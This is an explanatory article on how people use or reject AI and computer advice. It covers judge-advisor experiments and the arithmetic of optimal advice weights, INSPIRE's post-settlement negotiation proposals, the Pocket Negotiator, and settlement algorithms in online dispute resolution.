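# How people respond to AI advice in negotiation and high-stakes decisions

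## How the use of advice is measured, and how much weight it deserves

AI advice is a computer-generated recommendation, forecast or proposal that a person is free to reject. A radiologist may see a program's reading of a scan beside her own, a court may receive a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and two companies negotiating a contract may receive a draft settlement from software. In each case people make the final decision, so the advice changes the outcome only to the extent that they act on it.

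Research on the subject builds on two older bodies of work. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments to measure how much weight people give to advice from others. Statisticians have worked since the late 1960s on how to combine two forecasts into one that is better than either, and their results show how much weight people should give to advice.

### The advice experiment

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version of the experiment. Thirty students answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. The computer then showed them the same questions again, each with the student's own first answer and the answer of an "advisor", drawn at random from fifty answers that other students had given earlier. The student then typed a final answer. Nobody learned the correct dates during the experiment. Every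 final answer with a smaller error than average earned a bonus of one Israeli shekel, about $0.30 at the time.

Psychologists call this arrangement the judge–advisor system, and the "judge" is whoever gives the final answer. The first answer is essential because without it, a researcher cannot tell whether the judge followed the advice or already agreed with it.

The bonus gives participants a reason to use the advice as well as they can, but many experiments with AI don't offer one. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which workers recruited online made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described the components of pay, 47 offered a base payment plus a bonus and 41 offered only a base payment. Participants on flat pay lose no money by ignoring good advice, and they can finish sooner by copying it. Neither behaviour is strong evidence of what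 the same person would do if a patient's health or a pension were at stake, and a bonus of thirty cents only partly solves this problem.

### Weight on advice

The usual measure is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, sees an advisor's answer of 1830, and settles on 1890. She has moved 15 of the 75 years between her first answer and the advisor's, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.2. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given her the right answer.

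If the advice equals the first answer, the weight is undefined because its denominator is zero, even though the agreement may have made the person more confident. If the two differ by a single year, a trivial one-year revision gives a weight of 1. A person can also move away from the advice or overshoot it, which gives a weight below 0 or above 1. This was rare in Yaniv's data, where the final answer fell between the first answer and the advice in over 95% of cases. But researchers commonly record a move away from the advice as 0, which raises the average.

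The formula works poorly for yes-or-no decisions. If a doctor decides against surgery and a program then recommends it, the data show only whether she reverses her decision, not whether she becomes much less confident in it.

When a decision has several parts, people can move toward the advice on some and away from it on others. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, then showed them an AI-generated portfolio. Because participants could follow the recommendation on only some products, and no single portfolio was correct, the researchers recorded separately whether participants revised their portfolios, whether they moved toward the recommendation, and how far they moved. They also randomly assigned participants to an aggressive or a conservative recommendation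 and placed each final portfolio on the line between the two. The distance between the two groups' average positions shows how much of the difference in advice carried over into their decisions.

Weight is also distinct from take-up, which is whether a person consults or uses available advice at all. Yaniv's students saw the advice whether they wanted it or not, but a trader with an AI tool on her desktop can leave it closed. An experiment that shows everyone the advice cannot be used to study that choice.

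A given weight does not guarantee a benefit either. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to the participant's first answer or subtracting it, so half of the advice pointed away from the truth. Participants gave this advice average weights between 0.23 and 0.38, similar to those they gave real advice. Their average error barely changed, from 65.6 to 63.4 years, whereas it had fallen from 56.2 to 44.8 years with the real answers of other students.

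Advice can also improve a person's later judgments, a benefit that the weight does not measure. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), participants estimated the distances between European capitals. After receiving advice, especially good advice, they gave more accurate first answers to later questions, before seeing any new advice. A person who learns in this way may start closer to the advisor and therefore show a small weight.

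### The weight that minimises error

How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate it is, how accurate the person is, and how correlated their errors are. The standard result comes from Bates and Granger, who in 1969 worked out how best to combine two forecasts.

Let s_h be the standard deviation of the human's errors, s_a that of the AI's errors, and r the correlation between them. Assume that both are unbiased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average. If the person puts weight w on the advice, the error of the final answer is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's error. Its average square is

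(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and solving gives the weight with the smallest average squared error:

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

If a person's errors have a standard deviation of 20, an AI's have a standard deviation of 10, and the two are unrelated, the best weight on the AI's advice is 400/500, or 0.8. The combined error is then 8.9, which is smaller than the AI's own 10. The person's estimate improves the answer even though she is only half as accurate as the AI, because her errors partly cancel the AI's. The table gives the typical error of the final answer (the square root of the average squared error) at other weights.

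| Weight on advice | Error if r = 0 | Error if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (person alone) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A person who gives the advice a weight of 0.4 does far better than she would alone, but worse than the AI would alone. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she has to give the advice a weight above 0.6 to do better than the AI. Whether the advice "helped" therefore depends on what her result is compared with, and a study that compares only people with and without AI help won't show whether they did better than the AI alone.

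Correlated errors reduce what the person can contribute. At r = 0.5, the best weight on the advice in the example is exactly 1, and keeping any part of her own opinion makes the answer worse. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 only while the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 10/20, or 0.5. Above that ratio, the best weight exceeds 1, which means she should move past the advice, away from her first answer. Hardly anyone would do this in practice, and someone who stays between the two numbers does best by adopting the advice. Errors correlate when two sources draw on the same information, and radiologists who receive AI readings are among those who tend to neglect this.

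The formula also requires three quantities that a person can at best estimate. Claeskens and colleagues show that when the weights are estimated, the combined forecast can be less accurate than a simple average, or even than one of the original forecasts. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, few elaborate schemes reliably beat the simple average, and forecasters have often done better by ignoring correlations than by estimating them. It is therefore reasonable for a person to average her own estimate with that of an advisor whose quality she doesn't know.

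Squared error also assumes that an estimate ten too high is as bad as one ten too low. When a missed tumour does far more harm than a false alarm, the best weights change, and the review reports that they depend strongly on how unequal the harms are.

### What people do with advice from other people

People give advice less weight than this arithmetic recommends. In *Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997), participants moved their estimates about 20 to 30% of the way toward the advisor's. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) named this pattern egocentric discounting. Participants in that study could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. People also discounted an early form of computer advice. Yaniv cites a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants gave their own forecast about twice as much weight as a statistical one.

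In Yaniv's experiment with historical dates, students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. The advisors were other students and slightly more accurate than the participants, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable. Working backwards from the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

Later research has raised the estimate of the typical weight, but the finding still holds. In a meta-analysis of 53 articles with 17,296 participants, people moved on average 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 48% of the way when the experimenter described the advisor as good, 37% when the description was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor advice, though the last two figures did not differ reliably. People's beliefs about the advisor's accuracy predicted the weight they gave the advice, while the advisor's actual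 accuracy had no separate effect. There were signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true average may be somewhat lower than 39%.

An average weight can conceal very different behaviour. In Yaniv's data, 58% of individual weights were 0.3 or lower, 22% were 0.7 or higher, and only a fifth fell in between. Many people evidently choose one of the two answers instead of blending them, which affects their accuracy. In the example with uncorrelated errors of 20 and 10, a person who always gives the advice a weight of 0.4 has a typical error of 12.6. A person who adopts the advice outright in 40% of cases, picked without regard to who is right, and ignores it in the rest has the same average weight but a typical error of 16.7.

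Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own answer but cannot see the advisor's. On this account, people who can recall more evidence for their own view should hold on to it more firmly. Consistent with this, the more knowledgeable half of the students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less knowledgeable half. Two rival explanations are that people overrate their own abilities and that they dislike changing an answer they have given. Yaniv objects that neither readily explains why the weight varies with a person's knowledge and with the quality of the advice. This counts against overrating as the full explanation, but it could still be part of it. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, points out that people combine estimates well when their own is not among them, so poor arithmetic is a less likely cause.

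An advisor's reputation also affects how much people use the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. This is relevant to algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a human source that is no more accurate.

People want more than accuracy from advice. Harvey and Fischer's more experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for a possible mistake. If that holds outside the laboratory, people may rely more on advice when the stakes are high, even if the advice is no better.

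Yaniv's student participants lost little accuracy by discounting advice. Raising every weight they gave it by 0.17 would have reduced their errors by a further 3 to 6%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Most of the gain came from considering a second opinion at all. Discounting does more harm when the advice comes from a highly accurate AI. If the person and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, giving the advice a weight of 0.4 instead of the ideal 0.5 increases the error by 2%. If the AI's errors are half the size of the person's, the same weight increases the error by 41% over the best achievable.

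### When rejecting advice is a mistake

Whether a low weight is an error depends on the quality of the advice. In the reverse case, where the person's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the AI's 20, the best weight on the advice is 0.2. A weight of 0.4, which was too low in the first case, is now too high, and it leaves the person's errors with a standard deviation of 10, the same as if she had ignored the advice.

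Under-adoption means not using advice, or giving it too little weight, when using it more would have improved the outcome by the decider's own measure. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. A third category, justified rejection, covers cases where the person has good reason to depart from the advice. She may have private information, such as a patient's remark that was never recorded, pursue a goal the system does not take into account, or have reason to doubt the motives of whoever built it. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the thesis, similarly argues that participants in advice experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but discount it out of habits formed in a world where trusting the wrong advisor can have serious consequences.

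To show that rejecting advice was a mistake, a researcher needs to know what would have happened had the person accepted it, and to judge the result by what the person was trying to achieve. One case is rarely enough, because good and poor advice can each be right or wrong on a given occasion. The researcher needs to check whether the person's overrides, meaning departures from recommendations the person has seen, improve results over many decisions.

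Negotiation makes the test harder, because a second person must also agree. A student who revises her estimated date for the Suez Canal changes the outcome by herself. But suppose software shows a buyer and a supplier a contract that both would prefer to the one on the table, a change that economists call a Pareto improvement. It takes effect only if both accept it. If each accepts 60% of such proposals, independently of the other, only 36% take effect.

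The proposal also can't be checked against a correct answer. Its value to each side depends on that side's priorities and on its outside option, meaning what that side gets if there is no agreement. Usually several contracts would be better for both parties than the current one, and they divide the gain differently. A buyer who turns down a better deal may not have seen that it is better, or she may be holding out for a larger share. Her refusal counts as under-adoption only if it leaves her worse off than accepting would have, which depends partly on what the supplier would have agreed to next.

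## Negotiators who were shown a better deal for both sides: the INSPIRE system

Software can show a buyer and a supplier a better contract while they are still bargaining. In his 1985 column *Post-settlement settlements*, Howard Raiffa, a professor of managerial economics at Harvard, suggested that parties who have reached a deal look for another that both prefer before they carry it out. In the simple version that Weiss describes in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, the parties ask each other whether the deal could be improved for both. In the version that researchers later built into software, a third party that knows what each side wants searches for a better deal. If either side refuses the result, the original agreement stands.

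A third party can help because negotiators have reason to hide their priorities. If a supplier learns that the buyer badly needs fast delivery, he can charge her more for it. Once they have a deal to fall back on, each can tell the third party their real priorities at less risk.

### A deal that leaves gains unused

Suppose a bicycle maker is buying parts, and only the price per part and the delivery time are still to be agreed. The price can range from $3.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, and delivery can take 20, 40 or 60 days. Each side scores the options so that its best contract is worth 100 points and its worst is worth 0. The buyer is in a hurry, so she loses 30 points for each extra 20 days and only 10 for each step up in price. The supplier cares mostly about money, so he gains 20 points for each step up in price and 10 for each extra 20 days.

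Neither side knows the other's scores, and they split the difference on both issues, agreeing on $3.50 and 40 days. The table compares that contract with three others.

| Contract | Buyer's points | Supplier's points |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50, 40 days (agreed) | 50 | 50 |
| $3.50, 20 days | 80 | 40 |
| $3.75, 20 days | 70 | 60 |
| $4.00, 20 days | 60 | 80 |

Delivering 20 days sooner loses the supplier 10 points and gains the buyer 30. A price rise of 25 cents more than makes up the supplier's loss and takes only 10 points from the buyer. The last two contracts in the table are therefore Pareto improvements on the agreed one. Both are also efficient, because no other contract would help one side without hurting the other. But the buyer prefers the first of them and the supplier prefers the second, so they would still disagree about which to choose.

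### How INSPIRE worked

INSPIRE was a web-based system for research and teaching in which two people negotiated anonymously. Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, describe the case it used. One user represented Itex Manufacturing, which makes bicycle parts, and the other Cypress Cycles, which makes bicycles. They had to agree on price, delivery time, payment time and the rules for returning goods. The options on these four issues allowed 180 possible contracts.

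Before bargaining, each user studied the case and decided how much each issue and option mattered, since the instructions gave no priorities. INSPIRE turned these judgments into a score for every contract using conjoint analysis, which infers the value of each part of a package from a person's ratings. Users also recorded the agreement they expected and the least they would accept.

The two negotiators then exchanged offers and messages. INSPIRE scored the offers and plotted the history of the negotiation on a graph. The negotiation ended when the two agreed, one withdrew, or the deadline passed.

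If the negotiators agreed on an inefficient contract, INSPIRE showed them up to five efficient alternatives and invited them to continue negotiating. They could accept one of these or propose something else. None of the system's proposals was binding, and neither side could end up worse off than under the existing agreement, as measured by their own scores. INSPIRE was rule-based and had both sides' scores for all 180 contracts, so it could calculate which ones were better.

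### How many users reopened their agreement

More than 1,000 people negotiated through INSPIRE between December 1996 and March 1998. *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (Kersten and Mallory, 1998) reported that 59% reached an agreement and that 46% of those agreements were efficient. Only 18% of the users with an inefficient agreement wished to continue and improve it.

| Outcome | Number per 1,000 users |
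|---|---|
| Reached an agreement | 590 |
| Reached an efficient agreement | 271 |
| Reached an inefficient agreement | 319 |
| Wished to improve an inefficient agreement | 57 |
| Declined to try | 262 |

The 18% is the share of people who were willing to go on negotiating. Some of them may have rejected every alternative or failed to persuade the other side.

Cray and Kersten analyzed data through September 1998, by which time 1,210 people had used the system. They had 528 usable cases in which a user reached an agreement, and 318 of those agreements were inefficient. Of these 318 users, 66 (20.8%) went on to the post-settlement phase. Among those 66, 39.4% did not end up choosing an efficient agreement, which leaves about 40 who did, or one in eight of the users who could have improved their deal. This matches the earlier pattern, but the later sample includes most of the same negotiations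 as the first, so it is not an independent replication.

Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report*, cite earlier experiments by Teich and colleagues that found similar refusals. Students negotiated with the help of two other computer systems and often reached inefficient agreements. When the researchers showed them an efficient one, they did not want to move to it.

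### The dispute over whether refusal is irrational

In a 1998 letter to the *Journal of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Korhonen, Phillips, Teich and Wallenius asked whether negotiators always prefer Pareto improvements, and how someone might persuade the reluctant ones. According to Kersten and Mallory, who wrote a reply, Korhonen and his co-authors suggested that an expert could lend legitimacy to the computer's proposal or design incentives for a party to accept it. They also speculated that people with more education or work experience would be more willing to accept.

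Kersten and Mallory recognised that a negotiator might have good reasons to refuse a higher-scoring contract. If a buyer refuses one because she finds the original contract fairer, her scores left out fairness. Once it is included, the original agreement may turn out to be efficient. But they point out that if researchers can add an issue to fit any explanation a negotiator gives afterwards, they can make every agreement look efficient.

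Their own defence of refusal starts with how preferences form. Some concerns, such as fairness, time pressure, social status and empathy, become relevant only in particular situations. They imagine a compassionate woman preparing for a negotiation with an analyst, who asks about issues and limits. Compassion never comes up. It starts to matter when she deals with her opponent, and she makes concessions that contradict her earlier answers. The analyst thinks she is irrational, but people who know her well would find it stranger if she had followed the analyst's advice.

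Kersten and Mallory take rationality to mean acting consistently with the principles one lives by. A person's score in a single negotiation measures only a small part of that, so rejecting a higher score is weak evidence that she is irrational. They conclude that software should help users understand the problem and confront them with their inconsistencies, rather than steer them to a solution.

This argument has a weakness much like the one they found in the letter. If principles that a negotiator never stated can justify a refusal, it is hard to think of a refusal that would count as a mistake. The INSPIRE figures can't settle this, because they show what people chose but not why. The kind of software that Kersten and Mallory recommend could also provide a test. Suppose it shows the buyer that she has just refused a contract worth 20 more points by her own scoring. She might correct her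 scores, which would mean they were incomplete, or change her mind about the contract, which would mean her refusal was under-adoption by her own measure.

### Five explanations for the refusals

#### Wrong or incomplete scores

Small errors in the scores can turn an improvement into a loss. In the bicycle example, the buyer's scores give price a weight of 40 out of 100 and delivery 60. If she moves from the agreed contract to $4.00 and 20 days, she loses half of the points for price and gains half of the points for delivery. That is an improvement only if price deserves a weight below 50, so she would be right to refuse if she had understated its importance by more than ten points. The contract at $3.75 is safer because it is better for her than the agreed contract until the weight on price reaches about 67.

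Kersten and Noronha illustrate this point with an invented negotiation between a union and a company's management over salary and a production bonus. After the two sides agree, an analyst proposes a contract that raises management's score from 25.1 to 26.8. One manager says she sees no improvement, and the team finds it cannot state precisely how it trades salary against production. The managers clearly prefer one alternative to the agreement, but after a similar discussion with the union, the original deal stands. Kersten and Noronha say the reasoning in their example matches what a union negotiator told them about real talks.

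Scores can also omit things negotiators care about. Many experiments give participants a table of points to maximise. Teich, Korhonen, Wallenius and colleagues (2000), in *Conducting Dyadic Multiple Issue Negotiation Experiments*, suggest that people in such studies sometimes follow the points and sometimes their own values, which would make their agreements look worse than they are. INSPIRE avoided part of this problem by letting users set their own scores. But it told them that the contract might begin a long-term relationship between the two firms, and none of the four scored issues covered that relationship.

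Cray and Kersten found that 63.8% of users with inefficient agreements called their scores extremely or very useful. The proportion was 65.2% among those who declined to continue and 59.6% among those who continued, a difference that could easily be chance. So the users who declined had not simply dismissed the scores, although they may have found them useful but incomplete.

#### The cost of reopening the deal

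Under INSPIRE's rules, users could not lose points by continuing, but it would take more time. Kersten and Mallory suggest that a participant may feel her job is done once she has an agreement and want to move on to something else. Neither INSPIRE report mentions a reward for a higher score or gives the number of points the refused contracts would have added. If the gain was only a few points in an imaginary bicycle deal, it may not have been worth even ten more minutes.

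Cray and Kersten found that neither the time left before the deadline nor the average time between exchanges had a detectable effect on whether users continued. Users who continued had made more offers than those who stopped (p = 0.002) and had sent more of their offers with a message (p = 0.001). If users stopped simply because they were tired, we would expect the opposite. Cray and Kersten suggest that exchanging offers builds momentum, but they also note that many offers may be a sign that the negotiation was difficult and the agreement still felt unsatisfactory. These are correlations, and the paper does not report how large the differences were.

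Low stakes are still the hardest explanation to rule out. If they explain the refusals, we can infer less from the 82% refusal rate about real negotiations, where a better contract may be worth millions. But real companies also have reasons to refuse that INSPIRE users did not. A manager who reopens a signed contract may have to return to her board for approval, and she may reveal that she had room to concede more.

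#### Relative gains

A negotiator may care how her result compares with the other side's. Suppose the buyer and the supplier in the example each subtract one point for every point by which the other is ahead. At $4.00 and 20 days, the buyer's 60 points are worth only 40 to her, less than the 50 she already has. At $3.75 and 20 days, the supplier's 60 points are worth 50 to him, so he gains nothing by switching. These two contracts are no longer better for both sides, and either party could turn down the whole list without making a mistake.

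The calculation treats the two people's points as comparable, though a point may not mean the same to each of them. It also assumes that they can estimate each other's scores. The INSPIRE reports contain no measure of how users compared their gains. Users' ratings of their opponents' friendliness were unrelated to whether they continued (p = 0.94), which doesn't support the idea that they refused out of hostility. But a person who finds her opponent friendly may still not want to end up with less than the opponent does.

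#### Distrust of the computer

Korhonen and his co-authors suggested that people might dislike or distrust an outcome generated by a computer. INSPIRE's users had all agreed to negotiate through a computer, and most valued its scores, but Kersten and Mallory suggest that distrust may appear only when the system proposes a new solution after a difficult negotiation. Testing this would require showing people the same contract and attributing it to a computer in some cases and to a human expert in others. INSPIRE's users saw only the computer's proposals. Their refusals are not evidence of algorithm aversion, because they might have rejected a human mediator's proposals just as often.

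#### Reactive devaluation

Reactive devaluation means valuing a proposal less because of who made it. The buyer might like the idea of paying $3.75 for faster delivery until the supplier offers it, and then wonder what the supplier stands to gain. A neutral third party should reduce this problem, which is one attraction of Raiffa's proposal. INSPIRE's alternatives came from the system rather than the other side, so reactive devaluation in its usual form does not explain the refusals well. It could still have contributed if users suspected that the alternatives favoured the other side. To test this, researchers would need to present identical contracts as the opponent's idea to some users and as the system's to others.

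### Advice during the negotiation

Other systems give advice before the parties have agreed on anything, so a negotiator can use a suggestion in her next offer without reopening a deal.

Mitterhofer, Druckman and colleagues (2012) tested electronic mediation, in which software takes over some of a mediator's tasks, in a laboratory experiment on online negotiation. Their systems offered analytic support for the decisions themselves and behavioural support, which diagnosed and analysed the state of the talks and gave advice. Negotiators asked for behavioural support most often on the issues where they experienced the most conflict. Those who consulted it early reached more efficient agreements, but they chose when to ask, so they may also have been better negotiators.

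Rios, Strecker and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental research on bilateral negotiation*, randomly assigned pairs of students to negotiate with or without analytical support. The students represented an artist and an entertainment company, and had an hour to agree on concerts, new songs, royalties and a signing bonus. Each received $24 for a three-hour session, and those with the highest scores in their role could earn another $40. Pairs with support saw a rating for each offer, a graph of the negotiation and, if they reached an inefficient agreement, a way to improve it. They reached more efficient agreements than pairs without support. Because they had all three forms of help, the result does not show how much the suggested improvements contributed. It also does not show how many pairs used them.

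The Pocket Negotiator advises only one side. Aydoğan and Jonker (2023), in *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes*, tested it with 80 students in Turkey and the Netherlands. Each student played a job applicant and negotiated with a software opponent over salary, working hours, days at home, a lease car, a permanent contract and career opportunities. They negotiated twice, once with support and once without, and the researchers varied the order. The students received a full description of their own preferences and an estimate of the employer's.

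With support on, red bars showed how good a possible offer was for each side. A graph showed the estimated efficient offers, and the student could select one by clicking it. She could also press a button for a suggested offer, and the program advised her when to accept or walk away. Without support, she could only enter offers.

Students scored an average of 0.516 with support and 0.478 without it, on a scale where higher is better for the applicant. This gain of about 8% is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). Across the study's three groups, 45 students did better with support, 18 did worse, 15 did equally well, and two reached no agreement either time. (The published total for those who did better is 44, but the group figures add up to 45.) Students also made about 5.9 efficient offers per negotiation with support, compared with 2.4 without it.

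The benefit varied with the students' background. Computer science students, who had attended one lecture on negotiation, improved from 0.438 to 0.515. Business students, who had taken a whole course on the subject, improved only from 0.544 to 0.565, though they did better without the program than the other two groups did with it. Industrial engineering students, who had no preparation, improved from 0.421 to 0.440. The last two gains were not statistically reliable.

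Few students just followed the program's suggestions. The students clicked on the graph an average of 6.7 times per negotiation and asked for a suggested offer 2.2 times. Some said they had modified the suggestions or conceded more than the program advised. The nine students who used neither feature averaged 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the 71 who used at least one. Since the students chose whether to use these features, the difference may partly reflect their skill or effort.

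Students used the Pocket Negotiator much more readily than INSPIRE's users reopened their deals, but timing is only one possible reason. The students could see the Pocket Negotiator's graph throughout and try out an offer with a click. Their opponent was also a program that responded to whatever they offered, so they could benefit from the advice without another person's consent to each suggestion. INSPIRE's users needed the other negotiator to agree that the new contract was better.

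## Disputants who receive a settlement proposal from an algorithm or AI mediator

INSPIRE's users already had an agreement when the software proposed a better one, so they kept that agreement if they refused. Disputants, by contrast, usually have no agreement to fall back on. If a landlord or a former tenant rejects a proposed settlement, they may end up in court, at a cost to both.

Many disputes also come down to a single sum of money. INSPIRE could look for trades between price and delivery time that helped both companies, but when only the amount of compensation is in dispute, every extra dollar for one side comes from the other. The most a system can do then is find an amount that both sides prefer to no agreement.

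### How a settlement algorithm works

In *Online Dispute Resolution*, Hakimov (2026) and three co-investigators registered an online experiment to compare several ways of settling disputes. Two participants divide 100 points, each worth £0.02. Each participant has a random outside option between 0 and 100 points and knows only their own.

In the basic version, each participant privately tells the system how many points she wants. If the two requests add up to more than 100, the system recommends no agreement. If they fit, it gives each person what she requested plus half of whatever is left:

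proposed share = own request + (100 − sum of both requests) / 2

If the participants request 50 and 36 points, 14 are left over, so the system proposes 57 and 43. Both then accept or reject the proposal at the same time. If either rejects it, each receives their outside option.

Because both sides must accept a proposal, many disputes can go unsettled even when most people accept. If each side accepts 85% of proposals, independently of the other, only 72% of disputes settle (0.85 × 0.85). Each side would have to accept about 92% for 85% to settle. But the two decisions may not be independent, because a split that favors one person is worse for the other. If the two sides never reject the same proposal, only 70% settle.

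Mistaken rejections are easier to identify here than they were with INSPIRE because, whenever the requests fit, the proposal gives each participant at least what she asked for. Suppose the man who requested 36 has an outside option of 30. He may resent getting 43 while the other person gets 57, but rejecting the proposal leaves him 13 points worse off. Unless avoiding the unequal split is worth 13 points to him, his refusal is under-adoption. If his outside option were 45, he would be right to refuse, but then he should not have asked for only 36.

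Participants have good reason to request more than their outside option, because a higher request brings a larger share if the deal still goes through. The system follows a bargaining model that Chatterjee and Samuelson published in 1983. In the model's standard equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, a participant with an outside option of v requests 25 + (2/3)v points. Two people with outside options of 40 and 45 would request about 52 and 55. These requests total more than 100, so the two people get no agreement, although a deal would have given them 15 more points in total than their outside options.

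In this equilibrium, people reach a deal only when their outside options total 75 or less. Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2023), in *Experimental investigation of ODR systems*, calculated how often that happens when a computer draws the outside options at random. About 28% of pairs can reach a deal, another 22% miss a deal that would benefit both, and the remaining half have no such deal available. Exaggerated requests would therefore prevent 44% of the mutually beneficial deals before anyone used a veto.

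Real platforms have features that might recover some of these deals, and Hakimov's 2026 experiment tests two of them. One version lets both participants revise their requests once if the first requests conflict. In another, the system proposes a compromise. It estimates each person's outside option from her request, using data on requests and outside options from the basic version. Suppose two people request 62 and 46, and the system estimates outside options of 50 and 30. It splits the remaining 20 of the 100 points equally, proposing 60 and 40. If the estimates total more than 100, it recommends no agreement. A comparison group bargains directly, without the system.

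A compromise always gives at least one participant less than she requested, and it may give her less than her outside option. If she requested 62 and could get 61 without a deal, she should reject a compromise that gives her 60. Researchers therefore have to compare a rejected compromise with the person's actual outside option before calling the rejection a mistake.

Hakimov later added a version that corrects more for exaggeration, lowering each request by one and a half times the gap between the request and the estimated outside option. Suppose the requests are 75 and 55 and the estimates are 62 and 42. The original rule recommends no agreement because the estimates total 104. The new rule lowers the requests to 55.5 and 35.5 and proposes 60 and 40. If the original estimates were right, both participants should reject this proposal, so the new rule helps only when the estimates were too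 high.

The main results are still unpublished. The team planned for 800 participants in each of the first four versions and 600 in the last, each playing four rounds. The registration, last updated on July 8, 2026, lists no paper or public data and gives no settlement or acceptance rates. It does mention that requests did not differ significantly between the basic version and the one with compromises. This is a little surprising, because a higher request should raise the system's estimate of a person's outside option and therefore that person's share of a compromise. Participants may not have realised this. They knew that the system might use AI to generate a recommendation, but they did not know the rule and had little chance to work it out in four rounds.

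### Bidding to exploit the rule

Participants who know the rule and have time to practise may behave differently. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, studied a rule that online settlement companies used at the time. The defendant submits a sealed offer and the plaintiff a sealed demand. If the offer meets the demand, the defendant pays the amount demanded. If the demand is higher than the offer by no more than 30%, the software sets the settlement at the midpoint. This margin should produce settlements when the two sides are close.

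But the margin also gives the defendant a reason to offer less. Without the margin, a defendant who would pay up to 80 to settle may as well offer the full 80, because his offer affects only whether there is a deal, not what he pays. With the margin, a lower offer can save him money. If the plaintiff demands 75, he pays 75 if he offers 80, but only 67.50 if he offers 60, because 60 is close enough for the software to split the difference. The risk is that the plaintiff demands 79, when an offer of 60 would fail and an offer of 80 would succeed. Gabuthy and Marchand calculated that defendants should offer 79% of their maximum, or about 63 in this example.

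In a test of the rule, 160 students in Lyon played 40 rounds for money as buyers (the defendants) or sellers (the plaintiffs). Half played with the 30% margin and half without it. The software's result was binding.

Defendants offered 5 or 6% less than their maximum without the margin. With it, they offered 27% less in low-conflict disputes, where the two sides' limits usually left plenty of room for a deal, and 14% less in high-conflict disputes, where there was less room. Plaintiffs demanded far more than their minimum with or without the margin, and it did not reliably change their demands.

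| | No margin | 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Offer met the demand | 65.4% | 39.1% |
| Settled in total | 65.4% | 63.5% |
| Settled, low conflict | 76.5% | 69.2% |
| Settled, high conflict | 54.3% | 57.8% |

About a quarter of all disputes settled only because of the margin, but it also led defendants to make offers too low to settle without it, and the total number of settlements hardly changed. Defendants' average earnings per round also fell, from 22.0 to 19.0 points in low-conflict disputes and from 14.6 to 12.1 in high-conflict ones. Gabuthy and Marchand suggest that defendants bid less aggressively in high-conflict disputes because they were more worried about getting no deal. The margin's effect on settlement differed reliably between the two kinds of dispute, though the drop in low-conflict disputes was not statistically reliable by itself. The journal version, *Does resorting to online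 dispute resolution promote agreements?* (Gabuthy, Jacquemet and Marchand, 2008), reached the same main conclusion.

These failures happened because the students adjusted their bids to the rule. Distrust of a computer's proposal didn't cause any of them, because the students never had to approve one. A low settlement rate on a real platform is therefore weak evidence that people dislike its proposals. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to record requests and vetoes separately, as Hakimov's experiment does.

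People have less reason to exaggerate if their demands can no longer affect the proposal. *AI Mediation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a dispute over a terminated lease in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and got $275,000. Without revealing it, he asked both sides to commit to accepting it if they remained deadlocked. They agreed, resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. Because ChatGPT had already produced the number, neither side could improve it by making a more extreme demand. This is a single case, and the parties might have settled anyway, but both agreed to be bound by the number in a deadlock before they had seen it.

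### Mediators that join the conversation

An AI mediator can also talk to the disputants and suggest terms as they argue. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people online to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who claimed to have received the wrong jersey. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to agree on a refund, the two reviews and any apologies. Sellers divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them. They could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good result, but no bonus if either side walked away.

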